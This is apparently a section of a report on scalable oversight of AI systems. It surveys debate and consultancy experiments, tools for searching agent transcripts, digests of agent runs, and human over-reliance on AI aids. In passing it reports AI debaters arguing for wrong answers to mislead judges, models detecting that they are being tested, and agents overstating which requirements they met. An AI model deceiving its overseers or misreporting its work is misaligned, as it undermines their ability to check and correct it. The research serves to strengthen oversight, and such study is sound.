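While a critic gives the judge one machine's view, a *debate* has two experts argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to point out what the other has left out. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using science fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens that the judges could not read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could quote short passages, and a judge chose between two answers to a question about the story. In the comparison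 condition, called *consultancy*, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

| Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% of 154 judgments correct | 74% of 96 |
| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |

Judges in the human debates could not read the story and saw only 3.5% of it on average, yet they came within nine points of the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. They still depended on the debaters to quote the right passages. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence.

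Debate produced no gain with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so consultancy is likely to become more dangerous as models get better at arguing.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) repeated the design with 30 human judges and AI debaters, and found that judges reached more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no improvement from letting human judges question the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model that judged debates was right 77% of the time, compared with 75% when it read a separate case for each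 answer with no replies. Rebuttal may therefore add little, and the benefit may come mostly from seeing the evidence for both sides.

Newer experiments no longer rely on stories hidden from the judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people already have firm opinions. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated before non-experts and weaker models, and only the people corrected their judgments. This may be a reason to keep human judges despite the models' higher accuracy in the COVID-19 study. Opus's advantage over its judges was greater ability rather than access to a hidden text, which makes the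 experiment closer to the situation of an official dealing with a capable AI system.

### Search tools and digests for agent records

Developers increasingly use a model to search task records. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* introduced Docent, a tool for this. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the current version has a model read each record separately to answer a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. Another step groups the answers by cause. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offers a similar tool, Inspect Scout, which can scan thousands of records in parallel for refusals or signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

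Such tools are very good at finding patterns that a person can then confirm by counting. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes how Transluce used Docent to find out why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below its predecessor on a set of programming tasks. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of the tasks, compared with 29% for the older one. A search for a rare forbidden action is harder to check. It can miss cases of that action, as METR found, and is unlikely to reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to ask about.

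Other tools condense a single record. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In one task of the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the participants who saw those runs noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

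In the second study, participants used three kinds of digest to decide whether a finished answer was correct, and they could always consult the full record. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Digest | Right verdict when the agent was wrong | Right verdict when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
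| Summary with links to evidence | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The tasks differed between digests and the numbers are small, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' explanations are more informative. Many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little else. The researchers had also written the digests from the agent's account, ticking every requirement it claimed to have met, whether or not the claim was true. A digest like that would mark the charger agent's number as verified.

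For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into one interface. People found errors about two thirds of a standard deviation faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old interface.

*AgentGUI* (2026) tested another interface by timing eight people as they answered 14 or 15 set questions about each record. This measures how quickly someone can look up a fact. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because the readers knew from each question what to look for.

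### When the aid is wrong

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compares people working unaided, people with an AI aid, and models alone on 3,957 questions, with 416 raters. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted. One aid, built on Anthropic's Sonnet, showed three possible answers with a reason for each. The other, built on Google's Gemini, divided the question into subtasks and filled in its high-confidence answers.

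| Aid | People alone | People with the aid | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

With Sonnet's list, people did slightly worse than people without it and clearly worse than Sonnet alone. With Gemini's subtasks they did a little better than either. The averages hide a much larger change. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the list, and on questions it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. At those rates, the list would help overall only if Sonnet were right more than 69% of the time:

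16.1 / (16.1 + 7.3) = 0.69

Gemini's subtasks had a similar effect. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where the model was wrong and rose by 11.5 points where it was right, so the model had to be right only about 56% of the time for the subtasks to improve accuracy overall.

Unaided people recognised 89.7% of one set of detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's list and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. On one collection of factual questions, raters using Gemini mostly reviewed its answers instead of working independently, because 86.5% of the sessions left no subtask for them to answer.

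The study did not isolate the causal effect of the aids, and it judged whether the model was "wrong" by the model's separate answer to the question, which could differ from the advice that raters saw. Only 746 of the questions concern the actions of agents, and most of the rest are single questions or conversations, so the study is indirect evidence about long reports. Its results are consistent with a review of 106 experiments, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

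*Confirmation bias* (2025) is closer to the official's task. Its participants used online research to check long answers by GPT-4, and some also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The researchers concluded that judges who know that a system is usually right are hard to help.

How an aid presents its findings seems to matter. In fact-checking experiments, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when a model was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters. Contrasting two opposing verdicts, or showing search results and evidence without a verdict, seemed to reduce the problem.

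Studies of mammograms have found the same over-reliance. Patterson and Kunar (2024) report in *The message matters* that software marking suspicious areas helps people find cancers when it is right, but increases both misses and false alarms when it is wrong. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that warning people about this beforehand reduced their dependence and preserved the benefit. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people did better when they searched the image themselves before seeing the marks. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to on only 34% of trials and gained little.

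### Keeping up or signing off

McAleese and colleagues argue that typical people can no longer consistently evaluate the output of language models without help. The volume of output supports this claim, since reading the records of one incident would take 35 working years. Unaided reviewers also don't read everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking and rough judgment.

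The opposing view is that these aids lead people to approve work rather than judge it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability", because a person has formally reviewed the work but is poorly placed to find its errors.

Much of this disagreement can be explained by how much time the reader has. Suppose an official has an hour and a half to check the report with 300 claims, 6 of them wrong. She can check 30 claims in that time and recognises 90% of the errors she examines. If she picks claims at random, she finds 0.5 errors on average. If she instead checks 30 claims flagged by a program, and those include 80% of the errors, she finds 4.3. But if she has 15 hours and would otherwise have checked all 300 claims, she would find 5.4 errors without the program, so using it means she finds fewer errors if she checks only the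 flagged claims.

Two measurements would show how much an aid harms readers' judgment. The first is the share of errors outside the flagged passages that aided readers find, compared with unaided readers of the same output. The second is how often readers reject the aid's advice when it is wrong. A developer can measure both by planting errors that the aid is known to miss and adding some false flags. Aided readers' overall accuracy, their confidence, or a high rate of agreement with the aid would not reveal the harm.

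In ordinary use, readers can spend part of their time checking a random sample of the claims the program passed, as lawyers do with discarded documents. A sample from one report gives very little information. If the program misses an average of 1.2 errors among the 270 claims it passes, 20 random checks have about a 9% chance of including one. Over a hundred reports, 20 checks per report would turn up about eight missed errors, enough to estimate the program's recall roughly and get a first look at the kinds of error it misses.
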